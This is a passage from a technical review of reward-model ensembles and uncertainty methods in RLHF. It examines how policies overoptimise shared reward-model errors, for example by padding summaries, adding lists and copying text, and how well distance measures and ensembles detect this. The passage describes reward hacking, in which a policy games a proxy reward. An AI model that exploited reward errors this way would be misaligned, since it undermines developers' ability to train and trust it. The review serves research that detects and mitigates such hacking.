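Its largest reward models have 3 billion parameters and belong to a family that predates today's chat models. Current reward models usually start from much larger networks, which have often been instruction-tuned. People supplied the preference labels but did not judge the optimised answers, so the results depend on evaluations by T5-XXL and PaLM 2.

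As of December 2026, no one seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models or built further reward-model research on the 15 checkpoints the researchers released. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other questions. Van der Wal and colleagues found the same pattern in language models before any preference training. Models that differed only in pretraining seed had similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but their individual answers agreed only moderately, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

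*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* varies the model family instead of the seed. It first compares two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring answers to a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, the choice of base model explained about 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked single words. The study's own reward models, trained with identical data and settings, showed the same kind of split. But Gemma and Llama differ in architecture, size, training text and instruction tuning, so these results can't show what changing the seed alone would do.

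### The cost of another pretraining run

Once trained, a pretrain ensemble takes no more compute to run than a fine-tune ensemble of the same size, since both need one pass per member. The extra compute goes into pretraining the checkpoints. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT-Base, a language model of about 110 million parameters, 25 times. Each run took about 1,728 hours of processor time on Google's TPU chips. Fine-tuning each checkpoint took about 208 GPU-hours and 8 TPU-hours, which covered a search over learning rates and five repeats on each of several tasks.

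The gap is wider for larger models, because pretraining uses far more text than preference training. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a suite of ten 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models with different seeds, each trained on 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and never released. A preference dataset of 50,000 pairs has 50 million tokens if each answer and its prompt together have 500. One pass through it takes about 1/4,200 as much computation as one of those pretraining runs. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the computation required.

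A fairer comparison holds total pretraining computation roughly fixed. Five models of 770 million parameters have 3.85 billion in all, so pretraining them takes about 28% more computation than pretraining one 3-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text. In the best-of-n tests, the five smaller models did about as well as the single larger one on TL;DR (85.0% against 85.3%) and slightly better on helpfulness (79.2% against 77.9%). In reinforcement learning on TL;DR with λ = 0.01, they scored 2.04 against 1.73. At the next size down, the five smaller models did worse than the single larger one. Five models of 220 million parameters won 72.1% of TL;DR comparisons, while a single model of 770 million won 79.2%.

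Developers can also build an ensemble on public models from several families, which others have already paid to pretrain. Scores from different families need a common scale before averaging. Afrin and Shihab subtract each model's average score and divide by a scale factor, using a separate dataset for this calibration. The ensemble's members would differ in architecture and training text as well as seed, so their errors may be less alike than those of the five T5 runs. However, weaker members could lower the quality of the average.

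By the effective-size formula, in five of the six settings, two reward models from separate pretraining runs are worth more than any number of models from a single run. The exception is helpfulness at 3 billion parameters. On TL;DR at 3 billion parameters, two checkpoints fine-tuned five times each would be equivalent to 3.2 independent models, about twice as many as one checkpoint fine-tuned five times. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test such mixed ensembles.

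## Errors that every member shares

Pretrain ensembles did best in all six best-of-n settings of the T5 experiments, but policies trained against them still learned undesirable behaviors. Eisenstein and colleagues manually identified five, each far from both the initial policy's outputs and the preference data. Using reward models with 770 million parameters, they tracked each behavior during reinforcement learning in policies trained on a pretrain ensemble's mean score and in policies trained on a single member's score.

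| Task | Habit | In the preference data | After training on the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Answers containing a list | About 8% of preferred and of rejected answers | About 50% |
| TL;DR | Length of the summary | Preferred summaries slightly longer | Doubled |
| TL;DR | Text copied from the post | Slightly more in preferred summaries | Doubled |
| Factual summaries | Length | No comparisons | Fell rapidly |
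| Factual summaries | Summaries containing numbers | No comparisons | Fell rapidly |

The evidence of a shared error is weaker for some of these habits. Only three of the five members pushed lists to about 50% on their own, so the members differed somewhat, and a more cautious rule than the mean might have used that difference. The copying measure counts characters that appear in the same order in the post and the summary, so it would rise as summaries got longer even if the copied share stayed the same.

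The reward model's high scores for the factual summaries may be correct. A short summary without numbers is less useful, but it also contains less that could contradict the article.

### Why the members extrapolate alike

A new pretraining seed changes the initial weights and the sample of web text, but the corpus it is drawn from, the architecture, the preference data and the loss stay the same. If the comparisons slightly favour longer summaries, every model that fits them well is likely to learn that preference. Few training summaries are long enough to show where the preference should stop, so the models all keep giving higher rewards as length increases.

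Even a very small shared preference can have a large effect. Suppose every member gives lists a bonus of b, and the initial policy writes lists 8% of the time. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a list by e^(b/λ), so reaching 50% takes

b = λ · log(0.92/0.08) ≈ 2.4λ

At λ = 0.025, the weakest penalty used for helpfulness, b is only 0.06. With that bonus, a list would beat an equally good plain answer 51.5% of the time. Lists would be only about 0.4 percentage points more common among preferred answers than among rejected ones, and rounding both shares to "roughly 8%" could easily hide that gap. Real training stops short of the optimum and would need a larger bonus, but optimisation can still amplify a habit even when the preference data look neutral about it.

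Adding members would reduce the effect of random seeds, but the members' average score would still favour lists. In the proof by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the seeds' effect on the policy's true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members, so going from 5 members to 500 would cut it by a factor of ten.

Eisenstein and colleagues also cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where either answer could win, but underestimate it far from the training data. Two members might both score longer answers higher, but with length weights of 0.5 and 1.5.

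| Lead in length | Leads in score | Standard deviation | Preference probabilities | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5 | 62%, 82% | 10 points |
| 10 | 5, 15 | 5 | 99.3%, over 99.9% | 0.3 points |

Far from the boundary, the members' probabilities are almost the same. Their scores diverge, but the mean score grows just as fast. The penalised score, which is the mean minus one standard deviation, rises from 0.5 to 5, so a policy trained on it would still make its answers longer.

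### What a distance measure could flag

Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly represent how far an answer is from the preference data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which introduced BSPO, is motivated by the same concern that all members may err consistently on unfamiliar answers.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tested a distance measure directly. Their reward model passes each answer through a layer trained to keep information about preferences and discard the rest. They then compute the squared Mahalanobis distance

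D² = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the answer's position in that layer, and μ and C are the mean and covariance for answers from the initial policy. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that showed reward hacking consistently appeared as outliers. Miao and colleagues flag an answer if a distance that large would have a probability below 1% under a normal distribution, and they can also penalise distance during training.

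This test would probably miss the lists, because 8% of familiar answers contain one and no single list is unusual. A batch of 100 familiar answers should contain about 8 lists, give or take 3, so a test that compares whole batches would easily detect a rise to 50.

The distance test would usually miss a summary twice the average length unless other features changed too. If lengths have a standard deviation of 30% of the average, such a summary is 3.3 standard deviations above the average, which happens about once in a thousand cases. But in a space with 128 independent features, the squared distance, D², averages 128 for ordinary answers and the 1% threshold is 168. The extra length adds only about 11. Distance also doesn't distinguish bad answers from unusually good ones.

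### What a different base model changes

Using base models from different developers changes much of what stays the same when only the seed changes, including the corpus and the architecture. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tracks how long the base model's influence lasts when the preference data are identical. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama's preference for words about agency and Gemma's for words about communion narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

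On a second dataset, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. After the same number, reward models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from those based on Llama and Gemma. The researchers traced the preferences back to the word probabilities of the pretrained models. In all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" and Gemma more towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

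Adding a Gemma model to an ensemble of Llama models would therefore expose this leaning. The effect was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations across ten public reward models. Single-word answers can't show whether the families would also disagree about lists or long summaries.

Mixing model families should also reduce the effect of reward models' bias towards their own base model. *RewardBench 2* measured this bias by comparing how reward models ranked answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. If the policy and every reward model come from the same base, the whole ensemble may favour the policy's usual style.

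Choosing the highest-ranked public reward models doesn't guarantee variety. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that more than half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 used a Llama 3 model. Replacing the Llama 3 model with the best base model of similar size improved performance by 3% to 14%, so trying other families can help even without an ensemble.

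### How similar the errors of different families are

No one seems to have repeated the T5 experiment using different model families instead of different seeds. Most of the evidence comes from language models answering questions or acting as judges, and it suggests that their errors overlap heavily.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer raised agreement by 2 percentage points on the first and 7 on the second. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

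Kim and colleagues' third test is closer to reward modelling, because the models gave scores. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings to get each model's errors. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. By the effective-size formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

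In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used nine language models from seven families as judges. Together they were worth 2.0 independent votes on 1,000 RewardBench comparisons and 2.2 to 2.5 on three sets of questions about how sentences relate. In one of those three sets, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. But the panel had only two same-family pairs, too few to measure the effect of family.

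Some of this correlation may come from the reference rather than the judges. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the reference is indistinguishable from an error shared by all judges. If two judges' errors and the reference's error are independent and have equal variance, the measured correlation between the judges' errors is 0.5, although the true correlation is zero. The résumé ratings are subjective, so 0.65 may be too high. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These have the same problem, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Kohli's sentence questions are less vulnerable, since each reference label is the majority view of 100 people.

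Afrin and Shihab tested actual reward models, using a held-out Llama-based model as the reference. They chose the best of up to 32 answers with panels of one, two or four models. The panel of four had two models based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. It was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models, and the two DeBERTa models alone were equivalent to about 1.15. If the models' error variances are equal, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.75 between the DeBERTa models and an average of about 0.54 within the larger panel.

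This is weak evidence that differences between model families are more useful than differences within one family. Noise in the reference would raise both correlations, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. But Afrin and Shihab draw no conclusion about families, because both of their two-member panels were pairs of DeBERTa models. One unusually different model could produce the same result.

### Putting different models on one scale

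Public reward models produce scores on different scales. If one model's scores have a standard deviation of 5 and another's 0.5, the first mostly determines a plain average of the two. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which compares public reward models as training signals, subtracts each batch's mean score and divides by the batch's standard deviation. This equalises the spread, but it amplifies a model whose small differences in score reflect uncertainty. A developer could instead rescale each model so that its preference probabilities match the outcomes of held-out comparisons.

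Neither step removes offsets that vary from prompt to prompt, and a developer who downloads a finished reward model can't add the centring term to its training loss. In best-of-n, subtracting each model's average score over a prompt's candidates removes these offsets.

Differences in accuracy are harder to handle. The models in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* scored from 30.6 to 84.1 on RewardBench 2. Suppose the standard deviation of the errors is 1 for a strong model and 2 for a weak one.

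| Correlation of errors | Strong model alone | Plain average | Best weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |

The entries are error variances. A plain average is worse than the strong model alone in both cases. Giving the weak model a weight of 20% helps when the errors are independent, but its best weight is zero when their correlation is 0.5.

Kohli's results fit this pattern. The best judge was right on 95.5% of the RewardBench comparisons, while the panel's majority vote was right on 92.7%, and weighting votes by accuracy didn't improve the panel. But finding the best judge requires correct labels, and the best model may change with the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) put four public reward models on the same scale and found that which one produced the best policy depended on the language model being trained.

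Searching for high scores also changes how the ensemble compares with a single model. In a second experiment, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to select one of 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and selecting by the best single model, which was chosen on other problems, gave one for 7.5%. That difference is within sampling noise, but the single model clearly overrated its selected answers more than the ensemble did. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so the ensemble failed on most of the problems where it could have succeeded.

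### Bias in the labels

Disagreement between models can reveal gaps in the data if the models fill those gaps differently, but it can't reveal a bias that is consistent across the labels. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. A model that fits this preference gives the longer answer a bonus of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With 100 such comparisons, the estimated bonus has a standard error of 0.20, so models trained on different samples would disagree about it. With 10,000, the standard error is 0.02. More labels reduce the disagreement but don't remove the bonus, so the policy is still rewarded just as much for writing longer answers.

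In this example the models correctly predict what raters would choose. The error is in treating those choices as a measure of quality, so a better backbone or a wider posterior would not help. Random label noise, by contrast, has no consistent direction and averages out as labels accumulate.

Experiments with gold reward models can't detect label bias, because any preference the gold model passes on through its labels counts as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their larger evaluator on the same human labels as the reward models, so it might have rewarded long summaries too. This makes their manual inspection valuable.

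Comparing model families can help locate the source of a bias. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) studied preference changes caused by altering only a query's opening words. The researchers trained seven base models, from 350 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same dataset of legal questions. All seven were susceptible, so they suggest that the bias came from the dataset. The gap between Llama and Gemma after identical training points instead to pretraining. But agreement between families doesn't prove that the labels are biased, since developers may also train on much of the same web text.

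The prefix test works even when the models agree, because it changes one thing that should not matter and checks whether the preference changes. However, it finds only the biases that someone thinks to test. A broader check needs evidence from outside the ensemble, and another reward model may not be a reliable source. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different families as references and found that the rank correlation between them was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

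## Comparing the methods on fixed preference data

Training a policy against every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often compare uncertainty methods on a fixed set of labelled answers instead. *RewardUQ*, for example, compares two methods that vary only the head on a frozen backbone with two that also adapt the backbone to the preference data.

### Four methods on two kinds of backbone

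| Method | Backbone | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 MLP heads | Frozen | The head |
| Bayesian linear head | Frozen | The head's weights, under a Laplace approximation |
| Dropout, 20 random masks | Fine-tuned once | Which features reach the output layer |
| 8 LoRA adapters | Adapted separately for each member | The features and the head |

The dropout method has no separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy π on the comparisons themselves, and calculates a score from how far training has changed an answer's probability:

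score = λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Each mask sets a random selection of features to zero just before the output layer. The uncertainty estimate is the standard deviation of the scores across masks. All 20 masks apply to the same fine-tuned network, so the features beneath them don't vary.

The researchers ran every method on general-purpose Qwen 3 models and on Skywork reward models, which other developers had fine-tuned from Qwen 3 on about 26 million comparisons. The general models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and the Skywork models 0.6 to 8 billion, but the researchers tested LoRA and dropout only up to 4 billion because those methods required more compute. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). The test set was RewardBench, a standard collection of labelled answer pairs.

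### Measuring confidence and calibration

Each method gives an answer a score r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − ku to r + ku. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap, which means that

lead in score > k(u + u′)

where u and u′ are the two answers' uncertainties. The confident-true rate (CT) is the share of all test pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate (CF) is the share on which it is confident and wrong. With a as the accuracy, the ranking score is

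CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

If the 0.2 were 0, the score would compare the proportion of right predictions that are confident with the proportion of wrong predictions that are confident, and accuracy wouldn't affect it. If it were 1, the score would be CT − CF. The researchers chose 0.2 as a compromise, but accuracy still has a large effect, as these invented models show.

| Model | Accuracy | CT | CF | Ranking score |
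|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident at random, half the time | 80% | 40% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Always confident | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Confident on 60% of right and 20% of wrong predictions | 80% | 48% | 4% | 0.46 |
| Always confident | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.62 |

The third model has a useful uncertainty estimate but gets a lower ranking score than a more accurate model without one. A high ranking score alone is therefore not evidence of good uncertainty estimates.

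The other two measures concern calibration. Expected calibration error compares predicted preference probabilities with observed frequencies. The expected bound calibration error does the same for the ends of the probability range that the two intervals imply. For the lower end, it is

sum over bins of (share of pairs) · max(average lower bound − observed frequency, 0)

The upper end gives the same number, because the test includes every pair in both orders. Only a bound on the wrong side of the observed frequency counts as an error, so infinitely wide intervals would have zero error. Zero-width intervals can also do well, because their bounds equal the prediction and the bound error is then half the ordinary calibration error.

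The researchers chose each method's settings using held-out UltraFeedback comparisons. They discarded settings with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01, then picked the remaining one with the highest ranking score. By the calculation above, a model with no uncertainty could meet both limits if its calibration error was below 0.02.

### What the benchmark found

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, which counts against any claim that varying only the head is simply worse than varying the features. But the MLP heads did better with UltraFeedback as the training set, and the researchers decline to recommend one method overall. They plot the ranking scores without listing the values, so the gaps are hard to quantify.

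The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of method. Both frozen-backbone methods did much better on the Skywork reward models than on the general models, where they fell behind LoRA and dropout.

This is good evidence that heads need features suited to judging answers. It is weaker evidence that an uncertainty method needs to vary those features, because the dropout method doesn't vary them. Dropout and LoRA both use the preference data to train parameters below the last layer, and this alone may explain their lead on general models. A fairer test would compare several separately fine-tuned backbones with a single backbone that is fine-tuned on the same comparisons, then frozen and given a Bayesian head.

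The Skywork result has a similar complication. The 26 million earlier comparisons shaped the features, but the Bayesian head's uncertainty reflects only the 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons used to fit it. The head's good performance may be due in large part to its accuracy, since a linear head can easily recover a preference score from features already trained to produce one. The supplementary results show both higher accuracy and higher confident-true rates on the Skywork models.

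The methods differed less in calibration. Calibration errors mostly stayed below 0.10 and bound errors below 0.04. One exception was the ensemble of MLP heads on the general 32-billion-parameter model, whose bound error rose sharply. Ranking scores improved by smaller amounts as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

Every ensemble in the benchmark started from a single pretrained checkpoint, so the comparison can't measure how much uncertainty each of the four methods misses by not varying the pretraining seed.

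### Different multipliers hide the size of the estimates

The multiplier k was 2 for the MLP heads and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. The paper gives no value for LoRA. Suppose the estimated standard deviation for an answer is 0.4 with a Bayesian head and 0.1 with the MLP heads. Both intervals extend 0.2 to either side of the score, so the two estimates count equally in the benchmark, which can't show whether either raw estimate is too small.

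In training, a variance penalty with the same multiplier for both methods would be 16 times as large for the Bayesian head in this example. Hahami and colleagues point out that calibration becomes essential once the KL weight fixes the multiplier.

Another reason the Bayesian head's intervals are narrow is that *RewardUQ* uses the unweighted form of H, which at least halves u where comparisons are plentiful. With k = 0.5, the interval then extends at most about a quarter of the proper Laplace standard deviation to either side. If the Laplace approximation were exact, such an interval would contain the true score at most about 20% of the time. Low bound errors don't show that the intervals are wide enough, since even zero-width intervals can achieve them.

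The test for confidence is too strict because it adds the two answers' uncertainties without cancelling the uncertainty they share. A small multiplier may partly compensate for this.

The MLP heads' spread may include arbitrary offsets on the general models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, because the best settings for those models gave zero weight to the loss term that centres scores.

Varying k for each method and plotting the confident-true rate against the confident-false rate would give a comparison that doesn't depend on the choice of k. Each curve depends only on how the method orders the pairs by lead divided by total uncertainty. Judging the raw sizes of the uncertainties would require a separate test with the same k for every method.

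### Dropout, ensembles and conformal intervals

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a wider range of methods, including UARM, which it introduces. Its reward models are trained to predict ratings of individual answers instead of comparisons between answers, so their scores have no undetermined offset.

UARM is based on conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set the width of an interval. The reward model predicts quantiles that divide the possible ratings into equally likely bands. For a given number m, the method finds the narrowest run of m adjacent bands for each held-out answer. It then picks the smallest m for which about 90% of the held-out ratings fall inside their runs, and uses that m for new answers, so an answer with wider bands gets a wider interval.

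If new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the intervals contain at least 90% of ratings on average. Optimising a policy changes the distribution of new answers, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make the intervals unreliable.

All the methods in the comparison start from one Llama 3 reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, with an MLP head on top. The members of the "deep ensemble" therefore share a pretrained checkpoint and its earlier preference training. The description of the experiments omits whether the backbone was frozen. Training lasted up to 600 epochs, which takes little compute for a small head on stored features but a great deal for a whole language model, so the "deep ensemble" was probably an ensemble of heads.

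Pan and colleagues tested each method's uncertainty estimates by measuring the error of its predicted ratings on the half of the test answers to which it assigned the lowest uncertainty. The table gives the mean squared error, followed by R², the share of the variance in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.611 / 0.357 | 1.481 / 0.563 | 0.173 / 0.850 |
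| Dropout | 0.437 / 0.369 | 0.949 / 0.607 | 0.073 / 0.863 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.433 / 0.395 | 0.473 / 0.632 | 0.110 / 0.881 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.432 / 0.409 | 0.406 / 0.623 | 0.147 / 0.881 |
| UARM | 0.387 / 0.543 | 0.383 / 0.794 | 0.013 / 0.985 |

UARM did best on all three datasets. Dropout and the ensemble beat random selection throughout, but neither was consistently better than the other.

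The squared errors exaggerate some of the gains, because each method selects its own half of the answers. Dividing the squared error by 1 − R² gives the variance of the ratings in that half, which on UltraFeedback is about 3.4 for the random half and 1.3 for the ensemble's. The ensemble was most certain about answers with similar ratings, which are easier to predict. This explains most of the difference in squared error between the random half (1.481) and the ensemble's (0.473). R², which adjusts for the variance, rose only from 0.563 to 0.632.

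These intervals also measure something different from disagreement between plausible reward models. If raters are evenly split between 1 and 5 for a joke, the interval has to stay wide no matter how many ratings the developer collects. It is sensible to use the width to predict which ratings will be hard to match, but much of the width may be aleatoric.

The distinction matters for the way UARM would train a policy. It multiplies each answer's advantage by

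S / (S + N)

where N is a noise variance calculated from the width of the answer's interval. S is the variance of the scores in the group minus the average N. But the scores are the model's own predictions, which do not contain the raters' disagreement, so subtracting it can remove real differences in quality. The published formula also divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.64 to get a standard deviation. For a normal distribution the divisor should be 3.29, so N comes out four times too large.

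Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking and better alignment in their abstract, but their results cover only the offline predictions in the table. They leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

### Why optimisation can change the ranking

Two reward models can tie on a fixed benchmark and still lead to opposite choices. Backbone A computes only the sum of quality and length, while backbone C computes them separately. If each benchmark answer's quality equals its length, as in training, the heads on A rank every pair correctly, by margins too large for their small uncertainties to matter. The three heads on C agree exactly on these answers and also rank every pair correctly, so both models get a perfect ranking score of 1.

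Now a search finds the padded answer (quality 0, length 4) and the good one (quality 2, length 1). Subtracting one standard deviation gives

| Backbone | Padded answer | Good answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.4 | Padded |
| C | 0.4 | 1.1 | Good |

The benchmark had no answers on which the two backbones could differ. If the heads on C had also disagreed slightly about ordinary answers, C would have ranked below A on the benchmark and still made the better choice.

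*RewardUQ* leaves out policy training to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the many other things that affect reinforcement learning. No one seems to have measured how well its ranking score predicts the results of optimisation. There is more evidence about accuracy, which the score partly reflects.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from one Llama 3 checkpoint, each with a different share of its labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the gold standard and optimised policies against the other nine. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. For reinforcement learning, accuracy was most informative on test pairs whose better answer ranked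 near the top, the range that optimisation moves a policy towards.

Even these correlations may be too favourable. Every gold model came from the same checkpoint as the proxies, so an error they all inherited from pretraining would have counted as correct.

*RewardBench 2* includes a comparison in which a reward model's accuracy barely predicted the performance of the policy trained against it. Eight strong reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, but the policies trained against them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy.

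Rankings on fixed pairs can also reverse when the reward models are used to train policies. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied language models that judge pairs of stories by writing a verdict. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed pairs at all five sizes tested. Yet judges that answered immediately trained policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, with a clear margin in five. The gold judge that rated the policies also answered immediately, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges of its own kind, and a check with a different judge was inconclusive. Comparing two versions of the same reasoning judge avoids part of this problem, and the earlier version, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the later one, with 82.3%.

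Uncertainty estimates can also help with one goal and not another. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used MLP heads on a frozen backbone to choose two answers to each prompt for a judge to compare. They then trained a new reward model and, separately, a policy on the resulting data. The table shows the gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pairs chosen for labelling | Reward model on RewardBench 2 | Policy, average of four benchmarks |
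|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Most uncertain preference | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| Always the same large and small model | +0.100 | +0.137 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs did about as well as random choice for the reward model and clearly worse for the policy. Always pairing answers from the same two models gave the worst reward model in the table and the best policy. DPO trained the policies directly on the comparisons, without optimising them against the new reward models, so this reversal is evidence about the value of the data and not about resistance to overoptimisation. Choosing pairs by the largest plausible gap, which also uses the heads' uncertainty, did well on both measures.
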